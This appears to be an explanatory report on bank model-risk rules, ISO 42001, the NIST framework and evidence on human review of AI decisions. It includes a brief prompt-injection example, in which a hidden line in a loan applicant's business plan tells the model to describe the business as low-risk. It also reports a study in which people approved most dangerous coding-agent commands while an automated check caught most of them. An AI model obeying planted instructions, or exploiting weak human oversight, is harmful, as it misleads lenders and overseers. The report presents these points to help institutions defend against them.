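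A less favourable reading is that regulators withdrew the old framework from the newest systems without replacing it. The American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* emphasises that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI agents on their own. If the bakery's bank were American, detailed guidance would cover the score but not an agent that reads the score, drafts the contract and pays out the money. This probably also weakens the bank's validators, because a validator who wants to delay the agent can't cite guidance that covers it or warn that examiners will criticise the bank for ignoring such guidance.

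Defenders reply that banks' general duties still apply. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote in a footnote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on any tool outside the guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 opinion article in American Banker, argues that banks must still deal with the risks of generative and agentic AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners already have usable tools.

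Bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, their questions included whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

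In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request was still being planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies appear not to have issued it by early December.

The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own with a framework for examiners. It announced the framework on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the US government's new term for AI. The framework, OCC (2026), applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives it and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments could therefore rank as riskier than an advanced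 model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no requirements for banks. The framework still indicates what they could prepare. For example, before deployment a bank may record an agent's purpose, which systems it can reach, what it can do there and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework also describes a human on the loop as someone with the authority and "practical ability to intervene", so a clerk who watches 500 payments a minute would not qualify.

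State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published its own guide, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Critics want firmer rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which excluded agents. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The two sides disagree more about the consequences for careless banks than about what good practice is.

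### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada define models more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, published its definition in a 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23. The definition allows for qualitative outputs, so a written summary of the bakery's accounts could count as a model's output. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, even when those methods aren't models. A bank must identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for its model risk framework, which connects validation to the personal accountability British executives already have.

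In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Each model gets a risk rating, which determines how strict the controls are from design to retirement.

| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
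| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | No exclusion | No exclusion |
| Start date | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |

So an agent that prepares credit files could need a full validation in London and fall outside the model guidance in New York. CRA says international approaches are growing further apart. An international bank may find it easier to use the broadest definition everywhere than to keep three inventories. Bowman also chairs an international committee that is preparing a report on sound practices for AI, which could bring the approaches closer together.

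### Validating a language model

Validators can ask their usual questions about a language model, but they are harder to answer. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots". A model that predicts defaults has one use, while the same language model might summarise accounts in one department and answer complaints in another.

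Validators do better to test each use of a model separately, including the instructions the bank gives the model and the documents and tools the model can access. A bank that uses one model in 20 ways needs 20 sets of tests. It also needs to assess those uses together, because one fault in the shared model could affect all 20.

Suppose the bank wants a language model to read each applicant's accounts, letters and business plan and write a one-page summary for the loan officer. There is no single correct summary, so validators can't simply compare forecasts with results. They could instead take 300 old files and have credit specialists list the facts that each summary must include, such as existing debts. The specialists then count the missing and invented facts in the model's summaries. Two of them should mark the same summaries separately, because they may disagree about which errors are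 serious.

Even if validators find no serious errors in 300 summaries, the true error rate could be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, with 95% confidence). Across 20,000 applications a year, that would be about 200 summaries with serious errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 summaries without a serious error. A second language model could mark them cheaply, but validators would first have to check its marks against the specialists'.

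A language model can also write a different summary each time it reads the same file. If it leaves out one of the bakery's debts in one run out of ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and a set of ten tests still has a 35% chance.

Language models are also harder to validate because their inputs vary so much. A model that predicts loan defaults might take 14 numbers, and ordinary software can reject an invalid one, such as a negative turnover. A language model accepts documents as varied as a blurred invoice, an angry email and a business plan in Welsh. A dishonest applicant could hide a line in the plan that instructs the model to describe the business as low-risk. Validators can't list every possible document, so they test typical and deliberately awkward ones and have unfamiliar documents sent straight to an officer. The bank's instructions to the model need the same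 change controls as the model itself.

Many banks rent their language models, and the supplier decides when to update them. SR 26-2, in its advice on conventional models, says that suppliers may withhold their code, data and methods, but that banks should still understand the design and monitor the results. With a rented language model, validators have to rely mostly on results. If a full validation takes six weeks and the supplier updates the model every four weeks, each version will be replaced before the bank has finished validating it.

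The bank can negotiate for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, then rerun its 300 files before switching. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. Validators who reject the new version must then stop the bank from using the product altogether, which is difficult once 20 processes depend on it. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework allows for such difficulties by letting banks adjust the scope, frequency and independence of their checks according to how unpredictable a system is, how quickly it changes and how much they rely on suppliers. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves validators with little to cite when the business wants fewer checks.

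Agents are easier to evaluate in one respect, because validators can check whether a payment reached the right account. Validators can run an agent in a copy of the bank's systems with fake money and record every action, including attempts to exceed its limits. However, an agent may reach the same result by many routes, and tests of the usual routes provide little evidence about a rare one that ends in a large payment.

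When a bank can't establish through testing that a language model is reliable enough, it can limit how the model is used. For example, if the model summarizes a bakery's accounts for a loan officer, the bank might approve the summary only as an aid and require the officer to open the accounts too. Safety then depends on the officer as much as on the model, so validators should test the two together. They could plant errors in some summaries and count how many the officers catch.

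## What do ISO 42001 and the NIST framework change inside a firm?

Most firms outside banking have no validators who can block a model from use and no supervisor who asks to see their list of models. Two voluntary documents offer them a structure. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, and an outside auditor can certify that a firm meets it. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes outcomes for firms to aim at and offers no certification. A firm that follows either one in full has to write down who is responsible for its AI systems, but neither document specifies which decisions a person must make.

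Banks can use them too, including for AI unrelated to lending. Suppose the bakery's bank advertises 100 branch jobs, receives 6,000 applications and buys an AI tool that scores each one. Recruiters interview the 300 applicants with the highest scores, and the other 5,700 get an automatic rejection. The tool then has formal authority over 95% of the applications. If recruiters instead read all 6,000 with the scores beside them, the tool would have no formal authority.

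### What ISO 42001 asks for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC released ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers a firm's AI management system, meaning the policies and objectives the firm sets for AI and the processes it uses to achieve them (ISO/IEC, 2023). Many firms already have management systems for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as those standards, so firms can combine their AI management system with the existing ones.

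An auditor applying ISO 42001 to a bank examines how the bank manages its AI, and looks at a particular system, such as a hiring tool, mainly as evidence of that management. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

The bank first works out its role, because more of the requirements may apply to a firm that builds a credit model than to one that buys a hiring tool. It then sets the scope of the management system, which can cover just part of a company. In that case, "top management" means the people who run that part. If the bank limits the system to its human resources department, the head of human resources can approve the AI policy without involving the chief executive.

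Top management assigns roles, responsibilities and authorities, and the bank carries out two kinds of assessment. The risk assessment covers what could go wrong in the bank's use of AI. The impact assessment is a formal process for identifying, evaluating and addressing the effects on individuals, groups and society. It is useful because the bank might otherwise overlook harm to others that doesn't affect its own business. For example, if the tool marks down applicants who took two years off to care for a parent, it harms those applicants, but the bank still has plenty of other candidates.

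Once the tool is in use, the bank monitors the results. Internal auditors check whether the management system works as it should, and top management reviews their findings. If the bank fails to meet a requirement, it must deal with both the failure and its cause.

Annex A of ISO 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Some directly affect who decides. A firm has to define roles and responsibilities for AI and allocate responsibilities between itself and its suppliers. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a summary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that a firm must define objectives and processes for responsible use and must use each system as intended.

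The rule on intended use could stop an AI system from gaining authority by accident. Suppose the bank bought the tool to suggest which applications recruiters should read first. If busy recruiters start rejecting everyone who scores below 60, the tool is making decisions that nobody authorized it to make. An auditor who compared the recruiters' practice with the documented purpose could require the bank to fix this.

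The standard gives the bank much less help with choosing the purpose. ISO/IEC writes that the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and IAPP calls it "light on detail". A hospital and a shoe shop can therefore use the same text, but it doesn't specify how many applications a recruiter at the bank should read.

### How a firm gets a certificate

A company called a certification body carries out the audit. The procedure appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to assess certification bodies. The bank applies with a proposed scope and declares any consulting services it has bought. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

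The bank also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives the reason for including or excluding each control. It might exclude the controls on developing AI, for example, because it buys its hiring tool. It can also add its own controls. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that most of the controls apply to most organisations, and that auditors rely mainly on this statement to assess a firm's controls.

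The initial audit has two stages. In the first, auditors study the bank's processes and choose what evidence to collect. In the second, they check whether staff follow those processes. They might ask a recruiter to explain when to depart from a score, then look for records of recruiters doing so.

Auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, and ISO/IEC defines effectiveness as how far a firm carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the bank plans to have a recruiter read 20 rejected applications per hiring round, and the recruiter reads them, the bank has done what it planned, even though those 20 are only 0.35% of the 5,700 rejections. The auditors could still object, because they must also check that the bank has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for, but the audit is easier if the bank has recorded a low risk.

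Auditors can also miss lapses because they see only some of the records. If recruiters skipped the required review in 5% of hiring rounds, an auditor who checked 20 rounds at random would have a 36% chance of finding no lapse (0.95²⁰).

The certifier carries out the first surveillance audit within 12 months of the certification decision and another in the second year. The bank then needs a full recertification before the three years are up. It must tell the certifier promptly about major changes to its management system, but a supplier's update to the hiring tool wouldn't obviously count as one, so the tool could change several times between audits without the certifier being told.

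A certificate must identify its scope and the version of the statement of applicability behind it. It must also state that it does not authorise the firm to label products, processes or services, so the bank could not advertise a "certified hiring tool". Under the rules, such an audit is "not a legal compliance audit".

Customers should check which services an ISO 42001 certificate covers. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024 covered four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, which other firms use to build AI applications. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. If the bank's supplier built the hiring tool on Bedrock, the bank could learn something from the certificate about how AWS manages Bedrock, but not about how the supplier chose the scoring criteria or whether the bank's recruiters read the applications.

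### Who checks the certifiers

The bank pays its certifier, which may lose business if it fails too many clients. Accreditation bodies are meant to counter this pressure by checking certifiers' competence and impartiality. Since July 2025 they have had a standard for AI audits, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how firms handle issues such as ethics, data quality and transparency.

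Under these rules, a certifier may not advise a client on AI management or carry out the client's internal audits. If one of its auditors has worked for the client as a consultant, the usual safeguard is to wait two years before assigning that person to the client's audit. The certifier can't outsource the audit. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data, and it must not go ahead if it can't audit the system properly without that material.

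An auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year's experience related to AI, which may be part of those four years or separate. The auditor also needs at least 24 hours of relevant training and previous audit experience. Few people with only this minimum background could do the work of a bank's validator, who may spend weeks testing one model. The rules partly allow for this, since some kinds of expertise are assessed across the whole audit team.

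There are also few experienced AI auditors. A lead auditor must normally have trained on audits under someone who has done at least three ISO 42001 audits, but until 2027 at the latest, certifiers may accept three information security audits instead. An expert in passwords and access rights may notice that too many recruiters can change the tool's settings, but may not think to check whether its scores predict good employees.

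Firms could obtain certificates before these rules were final. AWS announced its certificate eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how Canada's accreditation body used a draft to accredit its first certifier, MHM Advisory. In the same paper, Jose Costa of MHM warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited companies. His firm competes with those companies, but the warning is sound because no independent body has checked whether they are competent or impartial.

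### What the NIST framework recommends

NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture across the firm. "Map" covers the purpose of a particular system, the people it may affect and its likely costs and benefits, which should help the firm decide whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers tests and monitoring. "Manage" covers what the firm does about the risks it has found, including whether to use the system.

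Each function contains outcomes, and several concern people's authority. Under one, "executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from developing and deploying AI. Another calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations". The outcome closest to the recruiters' daily work reads "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". At the bank, someone would have to write down when a recruiter reviews a score and check whether those reviews work.

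The framework also recommends that experts who did not build a system, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments. This resembles the challenge from a bank's validators, but the framework does not give these experts the right to stop the system.

Firms can choose which of the NIST framework's outcomes to pursue. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and that some organisations may choose among the categories while others apply them all. This lets a bank with two recruiters and one simple tool leave out what it doesn't need, but it also lets a bank that dislikes the section on oversight omit it and still say that it uses the framework.

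The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) shows how an employer can fill in what NIST leaves open. Under the policy, a reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me", before releasing AI-assisted work. Checking a sample may be enough for repetitive jobs such as reading scanned text, but higher-risk uses need a more detailed plan for human review. The policy links its rules to NIST's outcomes, but the state chose where to allow sampling. The "it's on me" test also makes individual reviewers feel responsible, which is fair only if they have the time and information to find mistakes.

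### Revisions, agents and particular industries

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which now carries a notice that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision will probably change the part of "Govern" that calls for diverse teams to inform decisions about risk. The notice does not list the separate outcome on fairness and bias, which matters more for a hiring tool. ISO 42001, meanwhile, requires firms to determine whether climate change is relevant to them.

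NIST also writes profiles, which apply the framework to a technology or an industry. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it published one on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. NIST has been slower to issue guidance on AI agents. An unsigned online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, gives the second half of 2026 as the expected time for NIST to adapt its security controls for agents, but no fixed date. For now, a firm deciding what an agent may pay or delete will find more practical advice in Singapore's framework.

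ISO 42001 is still in its first edition. European standards bodies have adopted the 2023 text, and Slovenia published its version in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the standard is not a technical specification for individual AI systems, and that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

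### The hiring tool under both documents

Both documents cover much the same topics. The table assumes that the bank has adopted all the relevant NIST outcomes and excluded none of the relevant ISO controls.

| Topic | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | What the bank still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and authorities | Document roles; executives take responsibility for risk decisions | Who answers for a wrongful rejection |
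| Applicants | Assess the impact on individuals and groups | Estimate impacts; evaluate fairness and bias | How large a gap between groups is acceptable |
| Purpose | Use the tool as intended | Specify the scope of its use | Whether the tool may reject people or only rank them |
| Human review | Set objectives and processes for responsible use | Define, assess and document oversight | Whether recruiters read every rejected application, a sample or none |
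| Supplier | Allocate responsibilities | Identify controls for parts bought from others | Whether to buy a tool whose maker won't explain its scores |
| Later checks | Internal audit, management review and event logs | Monitor the tool and involve people who did not build it | Which results would make the bank switch it off |

The last column contains most of the difficult choices. A bank whose tool rejects 5,700 people on its own could earn the same certificate as one whose recruiters read all 6,000 applications. Privacy and employment laws may rule out the first arrangement in some places. Both documents ask firms to take account of the law, but neither sets that limit itself.

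A firm that uses both documents can avoid doing everything twice, because NIST has published a table that matches its framework's outcomes with a final draft of ISO 42001. The table pairs the outcome on human oversight processes with ISO's guidance on responsible design and development, technical documentation and information for users. A firm that buys its AI will get much of this material from the supplier, so the bank could end up with a good description of how the tool's maker expects recruiters to check the scores. It would still need to find out what its recruiters do when they are short of time and have hundreds of applications left.

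### How many firms have adopted them?

Firms use similar terms to describe very different amounts of adoption work. A firm "aligned with" either document has compared its practices with the text, perhaps without any outside check. A firm that has "implemented" one has built or changed its processes to match. A firm "certified" to ISO 42001 has also passed an outside audit, while the NIST framework offers no certification.

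*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes the implementation of ISO 42001 at TVS SCS UK, a supply chain company with its own AI assistant. The company compared the standard's requirements with its existing management systems and built on its information security processes. It also planned regular interviews with staff about the assistant. A firm that already has such systems can implement the standard fairly cheaply, but may also change less than a firm that starts with none.

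Certificates are the easiest form of adoption to count, but good figures are scarce. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of ISO's annual count, gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. It lists 16 standards, including one with only 26 certificates, but not ISO 42001. At least one firm, AWS, already had an ISO 42001 certificate by then.

Certifiers gained accreditation only recently, which also suggests a young market. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that BSI, a British company, became the first certifier accredited for ISO 42001 by the UK's accreditation service in November 2025. A British firm with an earlier certificate must have used a certifier accredited abroad or an unaccredited one. In March 2026 BSI (2026) added American accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among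 first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported that a second British company could offer accredited audits. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification only began in 2024–2025.

In 2025, 20% of EU enterprises used AI, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by the Estonian standards body EVS. Firms certified to ISO 42001 are almost certainly a small minority of those that use AI.

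Much of the publicity about demand for AI audits comes from companies that sell audits or advice. BSI, which sells AI audits, writes of "rapidly growing global demand" for them. When KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own certificate, one of its partners said the firm had gained experience it could share with clients facing the same questions. KPMG Canada may well have improved how it manages AI, but it could also use the experience to sell advice, a reason to seek the certificate that a supermarket wouldn't have.

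Nobody can count the firms that use the NIST framework the way they can count firms certified to ISO 42001, because using the framework doesn't require registering or passing an audit. A survey that asks whether a firm "uses" it would group firms that apply every outcome with firms that only copied its four headings into a presentation.

### Do adopters behave differently?

Little of the available evidence concerns what happens after a firm adopts ISO 42001. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, by Mazzinghy and colleagues (2025) in logistics and by Ranjbar and colleagues (2024) in clinical settings, which reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after firms implemented the standard. Reputation and trust could improve simply because customers like to see a certificate, so those gains would not show that recruiters now overrule bad scores or that fewer good applicants are rejected.

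Comparing incidents at certified and uncertified firms would be more useful, but the results would be hard to interpret. Careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, and might have had fewer incidents anyway. Certified firms may also record more incidents because they have started looking for them. If the bank finds three faults in its hiring tool the year before certification and nine the year after, the increase could reflect a worse tool or better detection. Researchers would need to inject the same faults into AI systems at both kinds of firm and see which firms catch them, or compare firms that gained certificates early with similar firms still waiting for an audit.

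### The paperwork criticism

Without such evidence, it is reasonable to worry that certificates reward paperwork. Suppose a recruiter at one bank must approve all 5,700 rejections and does so in a 40-hour week, spending about 25 seconds on each. The software logs every approval. A recruiter at another bank spends the same time on only the 600 rejected applicants closest to the cut-off, about four minutes each, but keeps no notes. The first bank has better records for an auditor, but the second recruiter has probably saved more good applicants from rejection.

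The best defence of certificates is that good habits rarely last without records. The second bank depends on one conscientious recruiter. If that person leaves, the next may read nothing, and no manager would know. Sartoretto reports that organisations in Canada are listing their AI systems and clarifying who owns them. These are modest steps, but a firm can't divide authority over a system it doesn't know it has. NIST also argues that documentation can improve human review and make teams more accountable.

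The UK regulators' survey gives this defence some support. Almost all the firms had AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. A firm can write a policy and then neglect it, whereas ISO 42001 also requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and an external auditor checks the results every year. Certification should therefore add substantial work for a firm that has only a policy, even if some of that work is paperwork.

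The defence is much weaker when a firm claims that its certificate shows people are in control. Sartoretto describes ISO 42001 as "intentionally general" and reports, as a lesson from Canada's pilot, that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with criteria that auditors can test. Food safety and forestry already have such schemes. A scheme for hiring could require a bank to place 50 strong applications among the rejected ones and record how many its recruiters find. The recruiter with 25 seconds per application would probably find few of them, even if the log were complete.

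Until such schemes exist, the bank can improve its own records. If a rejected applicant complains, ordinary logs may contain the score, the tool's version and the name of the recruiter who approved the rejection. But the bank can tell the applicant whether that recruiter opened the application only if the bank decided beforehand to record that.

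## Do the people who review AI decisions change them?

People who review AI decisions change some of them, often making the results worse. Buyers at one American retailer rejected more than half of an AI tool's choices, which lowered profits. In another test, people reviewing a coding agent's requests approved about six out of seven dangerous commands. But late payments fell more for suppliers who could adjust an AI credit score than for suppliers who couldn't. How well review works depends heavily on the reviewers' working conditions, and even more on whether they know something the system doesn't.

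### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the bakery's bank asks one loan officer to approve 400 AI recommendations in a seven-hour day. With no breaks, the officer has 63 seconds for each file. If it takes six minutes to read the accounts and check them against the application, the officer can do that for only 70 of the files. The bank would need six officers to read everything.

The officer needs information as well as time. A screen that shows only a score and an "approve" button gives the officer no basis for disagreeing. The officer also needs the skill to spot a bad recommendation and the power to refuse it. Being able to send it to a manager who always approves isn't enough. And refusing must not carry a penalty. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes a page of explanation, an officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed will lose money by disagreeing. An officer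 who lacks any of these may have little real control over the loans despite having formal authority.

Patel gives a similar list in *It's still not magic*, a report on AI risks in finance: time, expertise, authority and the confidence to challenge the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds self-control and suitable intentions. A tired officer may lack self-control, and an officer who mainly wants to clear the queue lacks suitable intentions.

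Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated advice too readily automation bias. The EU's AI Act mentions it by name, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses. The Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of the bias. Making overseers aware is easier than giving them enough time to review each case. A bank can explain automation bias in a one-hour course and still leave the officer 63 seconds per file.

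### Why a high agreement rate proves little

If officers agree with the system on 98% of files, the head of credit can't tell from that figure alone whether they have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 98% of the time would agree with it just as often.

The agreement rate can't even separate helpful reviewers from harmful ones. Suppose the system makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and three reviewers each reverse 200 decisions:

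| Reviewer | Mistakes corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Right about half the time when disagreeing | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Picks files at random | 4 | 196 | 392 |

All three have an agreement rate of 98%, but the first removes every mistake, the second leaves the bank with as many wrong decisions as before, and the third nearly doubles that number.

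A better test is to plant errors. The bank could take 50 old files whose right answers it knows, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the officers' queue over a month. The queue would also hold about 8,000 real files, 160 of them with wrong recommendations from the system, so the planted files would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to only about 2.6%. The increase needs to be small because people who expect many errors check more carefully. The bank would also have to stop decisions on the planted files from taking effect.

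If the officers catch 30 of the 50, their catch rate is 60%, and the true rate is probably between 46% and 72%. This is precise enough to distinguish attentive officers from those who approve recommendations without checking them, but not to rank two people who score 60% and 66%. To measure the harm from wrong reversals, a second specialist would need to re-examine a sample of the real recommendations that officers overturned.

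The kind of error matters too. Half of the planted files might contain a fault visible in the file itself, such as turnover with an extra zero, and the other half a fault that officers could catch only with outside knowledge, such as knowing about the roadworks outside the bakery. Officers who catch all of the first kind and none of the second are paying attention but lack information, so telling them to concentrate won't help.

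Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argues for testing human oversight, and for not relying on it if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes harm worse.

### Approval fatigue among programmers

One AI developer, Anthropic, has published a planted-error test of this kind. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of a coding agent's requests for permission to run commands. That rate alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

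Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who used an AI agent in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

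In this study, adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have caught only six more commands than the check alone, for a total of 943. Another 110 would have got past both.

Users were much more willing to reject plans, and turned down 39% of those the agent presented for approval. A plan may contain more to dislike than a command does. But plans also come up less often and concern what the user wants built, while users get dozens or hundreds of permission requests, which interrupt their work.

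Many users had already stopped reviewing commands one by one. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that approved certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Even at a firm whose policy is that engineers approve every command, some engineers could easily be skipping that review.

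Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it sells the automated check and published these figures when making it the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Even so, the 13.6% figure would have to be very wrong for the supervision to be reassuring. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but that makes sense only if people see few enough of these changes to read each one.

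### When overruling the system hurt

Reviewers can fail by overriding too many AI decisions as well as by approving too many. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers who often went against an algorithm at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

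After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This was valuable to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the best. A manager made an exception by hiring one applicant while another with a better rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. Among the 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6–7% shorter stays by the workers hired.

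The managers might have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in their output data, which covered about a quarter of hires. Some apparent exceptions may also not have been the manager's choice, because the data do not show whether a green applicant turned the job down. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is uncertain.

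The study was not an experiment, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. Its results are also averages, so some of those managers may have been good judges of people. But if managers had mostly overruled the test because they knew better, their hires should have stayed longer.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested staff overrides of an AI tool at an American car parts retailer. The tool picked out poorly selling products that stores should drop, but the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices and kept the products. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer followed the buyers' wishes in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000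 products.

Stores that followed the buyers' overrides were 5.77% less profitable. For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The tool has no sales history for a new part, but the manufacturer already knows how many car dealers are ordering, and buyers often talk to manufacturers. The overrides lowered profitability overall because most car parts are not new.

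A retailer that looked only at the average effect of overrides would have abolished them and lost the gain on new parts. It would do better to let buyers overrule the tool only on new parts.

### When it helped

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that sell goods on credit. All of them used a platform whose AI model scored their customers and recommended how much credit to give each one. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider to move the recommendation up or down to reflect what they knew.

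Suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payment than the others. The benefit was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records but larger future orders. They may have deliberately taken more risk to win business, which would be a mistake by the standard of a model built only to predict late payment.

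The results cover two months, and one of the researchers, Costello, sat on the platform's advisory board. The study compares more discretion with less, so it can't show how well the model would do with no people involved.

HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. But *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car loans, found that lending by algorithm brought 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than lending by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on the riskier and more complex ones, which many firms would send to a person first.

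A loan can be hard to judge for two reasons, which may explain the disagreement. If the bakery has five existing debts, three kinds of collateral and uneven cash flow, the case is complicated, but all the facts are in the file and software can weigh them consistently. The officer has an advantage only when the file is misleading, which can happen even if the case looks simple, for example when the bakery has had eight bad months because of roadworks.

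*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading with records from a small-business lender where loan officers made decisions after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when decisions drew on soft information (knowledge that is hard to put into numbers) and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. Conflicts of interest also mattered in the car loans, where the algorithm's lead was larger at thresholds that gave people more reason to bend the rules.

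A firm can also learn which overrides to trust. At Zalando, a European online retailer, algorithms set most prices and managers can overrule them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there and found that some overrides helped the business while others harmed it. Software could partly predict which would help, so a firm could allow those and block the rest, leaving managers the right to overrule the algorithm only where their record justified it.

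### Disagreeing without correcting

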